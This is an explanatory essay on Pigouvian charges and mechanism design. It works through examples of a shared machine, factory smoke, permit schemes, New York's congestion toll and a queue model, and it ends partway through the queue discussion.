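# Charging for externalities: Pigouvian charges, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments and their limits when users' values are private and random

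## Externalities, private values and efficient use

An external cost, or externality, is harm that a person's use of something does to others without the person paying for it. A driver who joins a busy road slows the cars behind, and a factory that burns dirty coal raises its neighbours' laundry bills. Because self-interested users bear only part of the cost of their use, they go past the point where a little more use does more harm than good. Economists' standard remedy is a Pigouvian charge, a price per unit of use equal to the harm that one more unit does to everyone else at the best level of use.

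That charge is hard to set because the best level of use depends on what the use is worth to the users, and often only they know that. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments extend the idea to this case by charging each user for the total loss that his or her presence causes the others. Both kinds of payment rest on the same few definitions, most of which go back to one Cambridge economist.

### Private and social product

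Arthur Pigou succeeded Alfred Marshall in the Cambridge chair of political economy. McLure (2012), in *A.C. Pigou's Wealth and Welfare*, finds Pigou's central distinction in a 1912 book, with roots in a 1910 article. Later economists mostly cite the version in Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, which first appeared in 1920 and reached its fourth edition in 1932.

The distinction concerns what one more unit of resources yields when somebody puts it to a given use. Its marginal social net product is everything the unit adds, less everything it damages, no matter who gets the benefit or suffers the damage. Its marginal private net product is only the part that comes, before any sale, to the person who invested the unit. *The Economics of Welfare* illustrates the gap with railway engines whose sparks damage the surrounding woods. The railway company counts its fares and ignores the trees, while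 the social product includes both. In the vocabulary of external costs,

$$\text{marginal social net product} = \text{marginal private net product} - \text{marginal external cost},$$

where the marginal external cost is the extra harm to others from one more unit of use. (A benefit to others enters as a negative external cost, so the same line covers lighthouses.)

Investors respond to private products, so if a pound earns more in weaving than in brewing, somebody will move a pound into weaving. This tends to even out private products across industries. Nothing similar evens out social products, except where they coincide with private products.

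Pigou uses everyday examples of harm to others, such as a landholder who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land. Motor cars wear out the roads, and the public bears the loss. The drink trade adds to the need for police and prisons, and Pigou borrows from Bernard Shaw the idea that the trade's accounts should include that expense. He treats factory smoke differently, by looking at the benefits of preventing it. He lists smoke prevention among the investments that yield too little to the investor, because the people who gain cleaner buildings, healthier vegetables and lower lighting bills pay the factory nothing. Factories therefore spend too little on prevention and produce too much smoke.

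Pigou notes that if the two landholders in the rabbit example are landlord and tenant, the rent can adjust for the damage, so the harm is compensated. An external cost therefore requires both a harm and a missing payment. Kenneth Arrow's 1969 definition, which later became standard in general equilibrium theory, makes the missing payment explicit by treating an externality as an unpriced effect of one person's activity on another's welfare. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) shows that economists never fully agreed on the rest of the definition. Some wanted to keep the word for unintended side effects, while Arrow's definition includes almost any unpriced interaction. This disagreement matters little for setting a charge, because the rabbits do the neighbour the same damage whether or not the landholder intended it.

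Pigou thought that the parties to a contract could often correct a divergence between private and social product by changing its terms, but not when the harm fell on an outsider. The State could then step in, most obviously with "bounties and taxes". His examples were the special taxes on alcohol in nearly all countries and, as an incomplete and partial use of the principle, the British petrol duty and motor-car licence tax, whose proceeds went to the roads. Marshall had wanted anyone who built a house in an already crowded district to contribute to free playgrounds. Where the effects on different people were too complex for a tax or a bounty alone, as in the layout of a town, Pigou wanted an authority with direct control over building.

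Banzhaf (2020), in *A History of Pricing Pollution*, warns against reading too much modern theory back into Pigou. Pigou described three sorts of divergence between private and social net product: harm to third parties, tenants' neglect of land they will soon give up, and changes in an industry's costs with its size. Only the first resembles what economists now call an externality. The American economists who worked out pollution pricing in the 1960s spoke of "effluent charges" and hardly cited Pigou, and the label "Pigouvian" spread only in the 1970s.

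Medema (2006), in *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"*, adds that Pigou said the State *could* close the gap and left it to his successors to prove that a suitable tax would. In a 1935 lecture, Pigou held that economics was good at predicting the direction of an effect but poor at predicting its size, so prediction was at best "instructed guess-work". This is a problem for a corrective tax, which must be set at a specific amount.

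### Real harm and changes in price

Not every loss that one person imposes on another counts as an external cost. Suppose a new customer's orders push the price of an hour's machine time from 5 to 6. The other customers lose 1 on every hour they buy, but the sellers gain exactly 1 on the same hours. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches others only through prices. A technological externality directly changes what another person enjoys or another firm can produce. Smoke and delay are technological externalities, and nobody else gains the minutes that a driver loses in a queue.

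Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) explain in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* why price effects drop out of the total in a well-working market. The transfer between buyers and sellers cancels, as in the example. People also buy and sell somewhat different amounts at the new price, but for a small price change this barely affects the total, because everyone had already chosen their best quantity and a small move away from it loses them almost nothing.

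Pigou had already argued this point in practical cases. Some towns that owned a gasworks put off electric lighting until the gas plant wore out, and he called their reasoning a fallacy. The same reasoning would have made railways compensate the canals they displaced. Whatever the old producers lose through a lower price, their customers gain. A charge on railways for the canal owners' losses would in effect be a tax on carrying goods more cheaply.

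But Greenwald and Stiglitz stress that price effects cancel only if prices correctly reflect social costs. Where a monopoly, a tax or an unpriced harm already distorts the market, a price change worsens or reduces the distortion, which is a real loss or gain. They extend the point to economies where buyers know less than sellers or where some risks have no market, conditions they take to hold in all actual economies. If buyers can judge only the average quality of the goods on offer, for instance, anything that changes which goods come to market changes what every buyer gets. Ignoring price effects is therefore an approximation, and a good one where the surrounding markets work tolerably well.

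### What a use is worth

The calculation compares the harm with the benefit to the user, and the theory makes some assumptions about that benefit.

A user's value for a use is *private* when only the user knows it and nothing that others know would change it. The urgency of one's own print job is a private value, but an oilfield's value to a bidder is not, because a rival's geological survey would change it. A person's *type* is everything he or she privately knows that bears on the decision, such as the value of the job and perhaps how much a delay would hurt. Outsiders cannot observe types, so the theory treats each as a random draw from a probability distribution. An operator might know that values usually fall between 0 and 20 without knowing anyone's value today. In *Bayesian Mechanism Design*, Hartline considers the assumption reasonable for small schemes inside a large system.

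The theory also measures benefits in money. Writing $x$ for the decision, $\theta_i$ for person $i$'s type and $t_i$ for the money that person receives (negative if he or she pays), it takes the person's overall position to be

$$U_i = u_i(x, \theta_i) + t_i .$$

Economists call such preferences *quasilinear*. Someone who pays 3 for a use worth 10 to them is 7 better off, and a payment of 3 matters as much to a rich user as to a poor one. This is a strong assumption, but it simplifies the analysis. Payments between people cancel when everyone's gains and losses are added up, so one can decide who should use the resource separately from who should pay whom. The *efficient allocation* is the one with the largest total value net of all costs, measured in money.

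By McLure's account, Pigou counted a larger share of income for the poor and steadier income as gains in economic welfare, alongside a larger total income. An efficient allocation can leave the poor's share and the stability of income unchanged or make them worse.

If a pound does more good in one use than in another, moving it raises the total, so at the maximum the value of the marginal social net product must be equal in all uses. Pigou also recognised that this equality does not guarantee the largest total. He compared the possible arrangements to a range of hills, where the ground is level at every summit but only one summit is "the highest hill-top of all". A tax or subsidy that equalises these marginal values can therefore leave an economy with less than the largest possible total.

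### Four people and one machine

A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. Four people want to use the same machine at the same time. Using it is worth 18 to Ann, 14 to Ben, 10 to Cara and 6 to Dan. The machine can serve them all at once, but each user slows it down, and the delay reduces the value every other user gets by 4. With $n$ people on the machine, each loses $4(n-1)$, and together they lose $4n(n-1)$.

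Nobody charges for the machine, so each person compares the value of their own use with their own delay. Even if all four come, Ann gains 18 − 12 = 6 and Ben gains 14 − 12 = 2, so both will come whatever the others do. Dan would then face a delay of at least 8 for a use worth 6, so he stays away. With Dan away, Cara gets 10 and loses 8 waiting, so she comes and gains 2.

The table adds the four one at a time, in order of value.

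| Users present | Total value | Total delay cost | Net total | Newcomer's own gain | Harm newcomer does to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Ann, Ben | 32 | 8 | **24** | 10 | 4 |
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 42 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| All four | 48 | 48 | 0 | −6 | 12 |

Free use leads to the third row, with a net total of 18. The best outcome is the second row, with 24, and no other pair or trio beats it. Cara gains 2 by joining, but Ann and Ben each lose 4, so the total falls by 6. In Pigou's terms, her private product is 2 and her social product is −6. This loss occurs even though nobody has behaved badly or made a mistake. With three users, the machine produces the same net value as when Ann uses it alone.

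The operator could admit Ann and Ben and turn Cara and Dan away if it knew the four values, but it does not. A fixed rule favouring Ann and Ben would not work either, because Dan may have the urgent job tomorrow.

The operator could ask everyone to report a value and, without charging anybody, admit the group that would give the largest total if the reports were true. If the others answer honestly, Cara can get in by reporting 17 instead of 10. The best group according to the reports is then Ann and Cara. Cara gains 10 − 4 = 6, where honesty would have brought her nothing, and the true total drops to 20. Ben can anticipate this and will inflate his own report. If all four report 100, the operator admits all four, Dan sees the queue and leaves, and the result is the same as under free use.

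Regulators face the same problem with pollution. The Nobel organisation's account of *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* notes that a company claiming high costs of cutting emissions must be held to a low level of activity, or every company will make the same claim.

So a scheme that relies on reports has to make honesty pay, and there are two standards for saying that it does. Reporting is *truthful in dominant strategies* when honesty is best for each person whatever the others report. It is *truthful in Bayesian equilibrium* when honesty is best on average over the others' possible types, provided that the others are honest too. If $U_i(r_i, r_{-i})$ is where person $i$ ends up after reporting $r_i$ while the others report $r_{-i}$, the dominant-strategy standard requires

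$$U_i(\theta_i, r_{-i}) \ge U_i(r_i, r_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } r_i \text{ and } r_{-i},$$

and the Bayesian standard requires only

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[U_i(r_i, \theta_{-i})\big] \quad \text{for every } r_i,$$

where the average runs over the others' true types $\theta_{-i}$.

The Bayesian standard is easier to meet but requires stronger assumptions. Cara must have a sound idea of how values are distributed and trust Ann, Ben and Dan to tell the truth. The lecture slides *Introduction to Mechanism Design* (2014) assume that everybody knows the same distribution. Under the dominant-strategy standard, Cara does not need to know anything about the others, which is part of its appeal to computer scientists such as Nisan, who tend to prefer guarantees that hold in the worst case. The free scheme above meets neither standard. A higher report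 raises a person's chance of admission and costs nothing, so Cara would exaggerate even if she were sure that the others were honest.

The operator wants a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for Ann and Ben to use the machine and for Cara and Dan to stay away. On the day in question, the operator knows what a delay costs but not whose job is urgent.

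## The charge equal to the marginal external cost

The operator of the shared machine can achieve the best outcome by charging each user 4. Ann comes whatever the others do, because even with all four present she keeps 18 − 12 − 4 = 2. Dan would then face a delay cost of at least 4 and a charge of 4 for a use worth 6, so he stays away. Without Dan, Ben gets at least 14 − 8 − 4 = 2, so he comes. Cara would then get 10 − 8 − 4 = −2, so she stays away. The net total is 24, and the users do not have to report their values.

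The charge of 4 equals the delay that Ann and Ben each cause the other when only they use the machine. Any charge between 2 and 10 would also have kept the right two users, because people who can only come or stay away don't react to small changes in price. When users can choose how much to use the machine, there is no longer a range of charges that works.

### Two conditions and one price

Write $x_i$ for person $i$'s use, $X$ for everyone's use added together, $B_i(x_i)$ for what the use is worth to that person in money, and $D(X)$ for the damage that the total does to other people. A planner who wants the efficient allocation maximises

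$$\sum_i B_i(x_i) - D(X).$$

At the maximum, a little more use by anyone must add exactly as much benefit as damage. With a prime for the effect of one more small unit, the planner's condition is

$$B_i'(x_i^*) = D'(X^*) \quad \text{for every user } i,$$

where the stars mark efficient amounts. Users who pay a price $p$ per unit maximise $B_i(x_i) - p\,x_i$, and they stop where

$$B_i'(x_i) = p .$$

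The two conditions are the same if $p = D'(X^*)$. This is the Pigouvian charge, the marginal external cost at the efficient total. Each user then chooses the efficient amount while considering only their own benefit and bill.

*Pigouvian taxes*, part of CORE Econ's free online textbook, gives the same derivation for banana plantations whose pesticide harms a fishery. The charge makes the plantations poorer but does not change the efficient output, because payments cancel out when everyone's gains and losses are added up.

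Suppose a single factory's marginal benefit from $x$ units of smoke is $12 - x$ and the smoke does damage of $x^2/2$, so the marginal damage is $x$. The factory responds to a charge $p$ by emitting $12 - p$.

| Charge | Smoke | Benefit | Damage | Net total | Marginal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 67.5 | 40.5 | 27 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 54 | 18 | **36** | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 27 | 3 |
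| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no charge, the factory emits 12, and the total damage equals the total benefit. The charge equals the marginal damage only in the middle row, where the net total is largest.

### Today's damage is the wrong measure

The marginal damage that a regulator can measure today is the 12 in the first row. If the regulator charges 12, the factory stops altogether and the net total is 0 again, so the charge gains nothing.

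Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, illustrated this point with a hypothetical factory whose next unit of output does 50 cents' worth of damage now but would do only 20 cents' worth once the factory had installed smoke control and made its other adjustments. The right charge is 20 cents, because a charge of 50 cents would cut output past the point where cleaner air is worth its cost.

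The mistake can do as much harm in more realistic cases. In CORE Econ's *Solving the problem*, the plantations sell bananas at $400 a ton and grow 80,000 tons a year. The marginal external cost is $275 a ton at that output and $105 a ton at the efficient output of 38,000 tons. A charge of $105 a ton leaves the plantations $295, and they grow 38,000 tons. A charge of $275 would leave them $125, less than the $200 it costs to grow even the first ton, so they would close.

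Regulators can't observe the marginal damage at an optimum that nobody has reached, but they can approach the optimum by measuring the current marginal damage and moving the charge towards it in small steps. In the smoke example, a regulator who closes a quarter of the gap between the charge and the marginal damage each time sets charges of 0, 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. If the regulator instead sets each charge equal to the current marginal damage, the charge never settles. A charge of 12 cuts smoke to 0, so the next charge is 0 and smoke returns to 12. The swings would grow if marginal damage rose more steeply than marginal benefit fell.

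Baumol and Oates warned that such a process need not converge. They also doubted that any government could keep redoing a "fairly esoteric" damage calculation, given how many people pollution affects and how hard it is to put a price on health or scenery. They proposed that the authority instead use the best available evidence to set a standard for air or water quality, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary, and then impose a charge and raise it until the standard is met. These steps require only measurements of smoke. The authority can tighten the standard if meeting it turns out to be cheap.

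Baumol and Oates proved that the charge reaches a given standard at the lowest total cost, though the result is efficient only if the standard is right. Suppose one factory can cut a ton of sulphur dioxide for 10 and another for 100. Ordering each to cut its emissions by half wastes money, because having the first factory cut one more ton and the second one less would save 90. Under a uniform charge, each factory cuts until its next ton costs as much as the charge, so no such saving remains. This holds even if the factories don't maximise profit, as long as they minimise the cost of whatever they produce and treat the charge as given. In one case that Baumol and Oates cite, charges would have reached a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls.

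Berta (2020), in *Efficiency without Optimality*, describes the proposal as a compromise between regulation that worked but wasted money and a Pigouvian tax that nobody could calculate. Berta quotes Baumol's 1972 admission that the approach "sweeps those difficulties under the rug" and his warning that "councils of perfection" could paralyse policy. The smoke example supports his approach, because free use is so harmful there that any target between 0 and 12 is better. Where the damage is mild, a badly chosen target can leave people worse off than no policy, and Baumol and Oates wanted standards only where the harm was clearly large and cheap to reduce.

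### What the planner must know

The formula for the charge does not include any individual's benefit. Each user compares their own marginal benefit, which the planner never sees, with a price that is the same for everybody. The charge is therefore the same whether the demand for smoke in the table comes from one factory or a thousand, and regardless of which factory has the most to gain from polluting.

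But the planner can't ignore benefits, because the efficient total $X^*$ depends on them. To post a single rate, the planner needs the damage schedule and a good estimate of total use at each price. If the factory's marginal benefit is really $8 - x$ and the planner still charges 6, the factory emits 2 units and the net total is 12, whereas 4 units would have given 16.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, proposed a charge that requires the state to know even less. For a single polluter, the state would announce the whole damage schedule as the bill. A factory that emits $x$ units of smoke then owes the damage they do, $x^2/2$, so its next unit costs it the marginal damage, $x$. If its marginal benefit is $12 - x$, it emits 6 units, and if its marginal benefit is $8 - x$, it emits 4. Both amounts are efficient, and the state doesn't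 need to know the factory's benefits.

If the state is unsure of the damage too, Kaplow and Shavell show that it should charge the expected damage at each level of emissions. The factory will sometimes emit too much or too little, but no scheme could do better with the same information. They assume that whatever makes the damage high or low is unrelated to the firm's cleanup costs. They think this is usually reasonable, since how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with how a filter works.

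The scheme is harder to run with many polluters, because the marginal damage depends on their combined emissions. One factory can't know its rate until the others have reported. Kaplow and Shavell suggest either billing firms at the end of each period, once the total is known, or announcing a rate in advance and correcting it from one period to the next. They expect firms to learn to predict the rate, much as they predict input prices. This seems plausible for a power station that reports every week, but less so for a driver deciding whether to make one trip. A fixed rate also causes a separate loss when benefits vary at random.

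The derivation also rests on several premises, and each of them can fail. (Ronald Coase's objection, that the parties could often strike a bargain instead, is about whether a charge is needed at all.)

### Users who bear some of the harm, and monopolists

Baumol and Oates define the damage to charge for as the marginal damage to society minus the part that falls on the user. When Ben joins Ann at the machine, the total delay cost rises by 8. Ben suffers 4 of that and takes it into account when deciding whether to come, so he owes only the other 4.

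The same correction applies to the factory. Suppose its owner also owns half of the orchards that the smoke damages. The owner already counts half of the marginal damage, so a charge of 3 brings smoke down to 6. If the regulator overlooks this and charges 6, smoke falls to 4 and the net total falls to 32. The correct charge is therefore smaller when the user bears more of the damage, and it is zero when the user bears all of it.

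A monopolist presents the opposite difficulty because it restricts its output even without a charge. James Buchanan raised this objection in 1969. Let $x$ now be the output of a factory that is the only seller of its product, let buyers be willing to pay $12 - x$ for the next unit, and ignore production costs. The monopolist earns $x(12 - x)$, which is largest at an output of 6. With damage of $x^2/2$, that output is also efficient, so the right charge is zero. If the regulator still charges the marginal damage of 6, the monopolist cuts output to 3 and the net total drops from 36 to 27.

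To correct for this, the planner sets the charge at the marginal damage minus the gap between the price and the monopolist's marginal revenue, which is what one more sale earns after the price cut needed to make it. At an output of 6, the price is 6 and the marginal revenue is 0, so the gap equals the marginal damage and the charge is zero. If the smoke did twice as much damage, the efficient output would be 4, the marginal damage there would be 8 and the correct charge would be 4. The correction is smaller if the firm can clean its smoke without selling less. But the planner now has to know the demand for one firm's product, the kind of private detail that the charge was supposed to make unnecessary.

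### Damage that stops growing

Setting the charge equal to the marginal damage guarantees the best outcome only if marginal damage never falls. Suppose all the smoke damage falls on a laundry whose business is worth 32. Smoke of $x$ units costs it $x^2/2$, up to 8 units. At that point the laundry has lost everything and closes, so further smoke does no harm.

With a charge of 6, the factory emits 6 units, the marginal damage is 6 and the net total is 36. With no charge, the factory emits 12 units and the laundry, worth 32, closes. The marginal damage is then 0 and the net total is 72 − 32 = 40. The charge equals the marginal damage in both cases, but the total is higher when the laundry closes. If the laundry were worth 50, the total with no charge would be only 22, and the charge of 6 would be right. Even then, a regulator who arrived after the laundry had closed would measure no marginal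 damage and see no reason to charge.

Economists call damage of this kind non-convex. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, explains that the right Pigouvian charges can support any efficient outcome, but an outcome supported by Pigouvian charges need not be efficient. Murty credits the second result to Baumol and David Bradford, who showed in 1972 that strong enough harm produces the problem. A chapter of Baumol and Oates's later textbook, *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, adds that even a minor harm can produce it in an economy with constant returns everywhere. As on Pigou's range of hills, the charge marks a point where a marginal change brings no gain, but a larger change might.

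John Boyd and John Conley replied in 1997 that such cases arise largely from models in which pollution can grow without limit. They argued that real air and water can absorb only so much, and that the problem need not arise if people own and trade that limited capacity. Murty accepts this for resources in fixed supply but not for pollutants that firms keep adding to, such as greenhouse gases. The reply doesn't help with the laundry, which closes at 8 units while the factory can go on to 12. The planner has to compare total benefit and total damage at each candidate point, which takes much more information than finding the marginal damage at one of them.

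### One rate for unequal harms

A charge works best on the thing that does the harm. Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, criticised Pigou and later writers for taxing a factory's product when the damage came from its smoke. A tax on the product gives the factory no reason to burn cleaner fuel. CORE Econ makes the same argument about chlordecone, an insecticide that banana growers used in Guadeloupe and Martinique. Growers had other ways to grow bananas, so a charge on the chemical would have encouraged them to switch, while a charge on bananas would only have reduced the crop. The French government imposed neither charge and banned the chemical in 1993, 14 years after it was first listed as carcinogenic.

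Often nobody can meter the harm itself. Governments tax petrol because they can't cheaply measure what comes out of each exhaust pipe, and two cars can burn the same litre and do very different damage. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single rate for such cases. Let $e_i$ be the harm per unit of user $i$'s use, and $r_i$ the amount by which that user cuts back when the charge rises by one unit. A small increase in the charge spares others $e_i r_i$ and costs the user about $p\,r_i$ in lost benefit. At the best rate these effects balance over all users, so

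$$p = \frac{\sum_i e_i r_i}{\sum_i r_i},$$

which is an average of the harms weighted by how strongly each user responds. Suppose a clean car does harm of 1 per mile and a dirty one 5. If the dirty car's owner cuts back three times as much as the other owner, the best rate is 4, although the plain average is 3. It still overcharges the clean car and undercharges the dirty one.

In *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (2013), Christopher Knittel and Ryan Sandler measured how the mileage of cars in California responded to fuel prices between 1998 and 2008. They used about 120 million records from the state's compulsory smog checks, which give each car's emissions and odometer reading. For a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices, the average car's mileage fell by about 1.5 per cent over two years. It fell by 2.9 per cent among the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides,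 and hardly changed among the cleanest quarter. Part of the reason is that poorer people drive older cars and react more to prices, and that families with two cars switch to the newer one when fuel gets expensive.

By Diamond's formula, the best uniform petrol tax is then about 50 per cent higher than one based on average emissions, but it removes only about 30 per cent of the deadweight loss, the net benefit society loses because drivers ignore their pollution. The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018), also puts the share at under a third.

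Their model makes clear why the remainder is so large. If harm per mile follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of very dirty cars, the fraction of the loss that survives the best uniform tax is

$$1 - e^{-\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the logarithm of harm per mile. The fraction depends only on how unequal the cars are. Setting the tax separately in each county would remove less than 5 percentage points more of the loss. Scrapping the dirtiest tenth of cars would cut the remaining loss by 14 points, and the largest gains come from taxing cars by type, above all by age. So a single rate can be much better than nothing and still leave most of the problem in place, and the remedy is to find some cheap, observable sign of who does the most harm.

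### Revenue, entry and exit

At a charge of 6 the factory pays 6 × 6 = 36, although its smoke does damage of only 18, because it pays the rate of the last and most harmful unit on every unit. This doesn't change how much the factory emits if it stays open, but it may make the factory close. Suppose the factory has a benefit of 54 and a fixed cost of 25 a year. Society is better off by 54 − 18 − 25 = 11 if it operates, but the factory itself is left with 54 − 36 − 25 = −7, so it closes.

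Collinge and Oates (1982), in *Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs*, set out this objection and a solution. The authority prints numbered permits, each for one unit of smoke per period, and sets the rent on each equal to the extra damage that unit does when all lower-numbered permits are in use. In the smoke example the rents are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. The factory takes the cheapest permits first and stops after the sixth, because a seventh would cost 6.5 and bring in 5.5. Its rents add up to 18, which equals the damage it does, and it stays open. As with Kaplow and Shavell's schedule, the authority needs to know the damage schedule but nothing about the factory's benefits.

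When there are many small polluters, they trade the permits. A permit with a low rent sells for a high price, so every polluter ends up paying the same amount per unit, the Pigouvian charge. The original objection then disappears. If a thousand workshops emit 6 units between them, each pays almost exactly the damage that closing it would prevent, even though together they pay more than the total damage.

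Setting the charge is hard when there are a few large polluters. A large newcomer adds smoke and must buy permits from the existing firms, which then have to clean up more. Collinge and Oates show that its total payment covers both the extra damage and the other firms' extra costs, which together are the whole loss its presence causes. The payment depends on what the other firms would have done without it.

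Equally efficient policies can divide the burden differently, and efficiency alone does not determine who should bear it. In CORE Econ's banana example, the plantations' surplus is about $8 million a year without any policy. A cap at the efficient output would leave them about $5.8 million, while the charge would leave them about $1.8 million, with the same output and pollution. Collinge and Oates cite a 1980 RAND study of certain halocarbon emissions, which estimated that cleaning up would cost firms about $110 million and buying the permits about $1,400 million. The permit payments are a transfer and waste no resources, but they give firms a strong reason to oppose the scheme, so Collinge and Oates considered distributing the initial permits by lottery. The allocation must not depend on how much a firm currently emits, or firms will pollute more to qualify.

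### Ability to pay

The formula measures benefits in money, and how much people will pay depends on their wealth. A charge of 6 turns away a poor driver who would pay at most 5 to reach a clinic and admits a rich one who would pay 10 to avoid a short walk. This result is efficient under the quasilinear assumption, but anyone who thinks a pound matters more to the poor driver has a reason to object.

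According to *On atmosphere externality and corrective taxes* (Sheshinski, 2004), a uniform tax is ideal when only the total harm matters, but a government that also wants to redistribute income needs personalised taxes. Each household would pay a common rate plus or minus an amount that depends on its income and how it responds to prices. *Pigouvian Income Taxation* (2024) develops such a scheme for carbon emissions, in which the government collects an income-dependent payment for the harm through the income tax.

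Other public-finance economists would keep one price for the harm and leave fairness to the income tax. They argue that any set of income-dependent charges can be replaced by a uniform charge and an adjusted income tax that leave everyone as well off and the government no poorer. The argument assumes that people's taste for the polluting good doesn't depend on how much they work. It is also weaker when people with the same income use very different amounts of the good. If a nurse drives forty miles to work and a clerk on the same salary walks, any income tax cut that makes up the nurse's loss overcompensates the clerk.

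## Charges for congested roads and queues

Users of a crowded road or a queue harm each other by causing delay. Pigou illustrated this in the 1920 edition of *The Economics of Welfare* with two roads between the same two places. In the modern form of the example, the wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so with free choice everybody drives on it. Then $x = 1$, the trip takes everyone an hour, and the wide road stands empty. A planner who could assign drivers to roads would minimise the average time

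$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers arrive in half an hour and the others take an hour, as before.

A toll can produce the same split. One more driver on the narrow road slows the share $x$ of drivers already there, so the marginal external cost is $x$, or 1/2 at the best split. If an hour is worth 1 to every driver, a toll of 1/2 means that drivers on the narrow road lose time worth 1/2 and pay 1/2, for a total equal to an hour on the wide road. No driver is better off than without the toll. The whole gain, an average of 1/4 per driver, is toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if somebody spends it on them or gives it back.

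The American economist Frank Knight replied in 1924, in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, that the good road was overcrowded because nobody owned it. A private owner who charges $t$ attracts drivers until $x + t = 1$ and therefore collects $t(1 - t)$. This revenue is largest at $t = 1/2$, the toll the planner would choose. Each driver's time plus toll stays at 1 because the wide road is always available at that cost, so the owner's revenue equals the value of the time drivers save when fewer of them use the good road. Pigou dropped the two-road example from later editions.

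Knight's result depends on the free road never becoming congested. Suppose the second road also slows with use and takes $1 - x$ hours. Without a toll, drivers split evenly between the roads and everyone takes half an hour, which is the best possible outcome. An owner of the first road would still charge 1/2. Only a quarter of the drivers would pay, and the average time would rise to 5/8 of an hour. The owner profits by pushing drivers onto the second road and slowing it down.

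### New York's charge

New York introduced the first American charge for entering a city centre in January 2025. Drivers pay $9 a day to take a car into Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*, trucks and buses pay between $14.40 and $21.60, and the charge is $0.75 for each taxi trip and $1.50 for each rideshare trip.

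The main evidence on traffic comes from Google Maps data. In the first version of their paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues compared New York with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore from September 2024 to February 2025. They estimated that the toll raised average speeds in the zone by 15 per cent. The revised version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2025), used a generalised synthetic control, which estimates from traffic elsewhere how New York's would have moved without the toll. This lowered the estimate to 11 per cent. Cook and colleagues also found that the toll barely changed how many people visited the zone on foot, how much they spent there or how clean the air was.

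Traffic sped up beyond the zone too, most on the roads that drivers take into it. In Pigou's example, the toll helps nobody on the free road, because that road always takes an hour. New York's free roads carry some of the same cars as the tolled ones, so a driver who gives up a trip to Manhattan leaves more room in Queens as well. Cook and colleagues calculate that most of the gain to drivers comes from untolled trips, because there are far more of them, though each gets only slightly faster.

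Changes in speed varied widely between streets, which the averages do not show. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Has New York's Congestion Pricing Reduced Congestion?* cites data from a public dashboard in which speeds rose from 7.6 to 15.5 miles per hour on Eighth Avenue north of Times Square but fell from 3.9 to 1.7 on 42nd Street near Grand Central. Supporters of the toll count about 80,000 fewer vehicles a day, a drop of roughly 12 per cent.

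These studies show that drivers respond to a price and that traffic then moves faster, but not that $9 is the right price. The toll was meant primarily to raise money for public transport, and it raised $500 million in 2025. It also reflects harm only crudely, since a car pays the same whether it drives one block or circles all day. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the toll falls much more heavily on private cars than on taxis, ride-hailing and deliveries. Because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone, Ostrovsky and Yang consider the toll unfair and relatively ineffective there.

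The toll is still in force, although the Trump administration has tried to end it. A federal judge ruled against the administration in March 2026, and it appealed in June. In July, the Second Circuit rejected a bid by two suburban counties to pause the toll (Uebelacker 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). The administration's appeal was still before that court on 30 November (Meyer and Colon 2026, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*). That month, the Federal Highway Administration offered other cities $100 million for projects to reduce traffic, including congestion pricing.

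### A queue that arrivals cannot see

Wayne Leeman argued in a 1964 journal letter that prices could shorten queues. The statistician Pinhas Naor put the argument into mathematical form in a model published in 1969. He compared queues with road traffic, and at a 1965 colloquium in Copenhagen he had heard Martin Beckmann argue that drivers who each choose their own best route don't produce the best traffic overall. Naor's model covers customers who can see the queue. The calculation is easier when customers can't see it, as with calls to a busy office.

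Queues differ from the two roads because their length depends on chance. If customers arrive at regular intervals and the server is fast enough, nobody waits. If they arrive at random, they sometimes bunch up and a line forms, even though the server is idle much of the time. Hassin and Haviv, in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, credit Niels Knudsen with the point that a charge can therefore be worthwhile even for a service that has more than enough capacity on average.

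In the standard model, customers arrive independently at an average rate $\lambda$ and one server handles them in turn. Service takes 1 unit of time on average, and its length is random in such a way that the time remaining never depends on the time already spent (an exponential distribution). If everyone who arrives joins, the average time a customer spends waiting and in service is

$$W = \frac{1}{1 - \lambda}.$$

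Suppose each unit of time costs a customer 1, the service is worth 4 to everyone, and there are more potential customers than the server could handle. Without a charge, people keep joining as long as $W$ is below 4. The arrival rate settles at 0.75, where $W$ is 4. The cost of a customer's time then equals the value of the service, so nobody gains from it.

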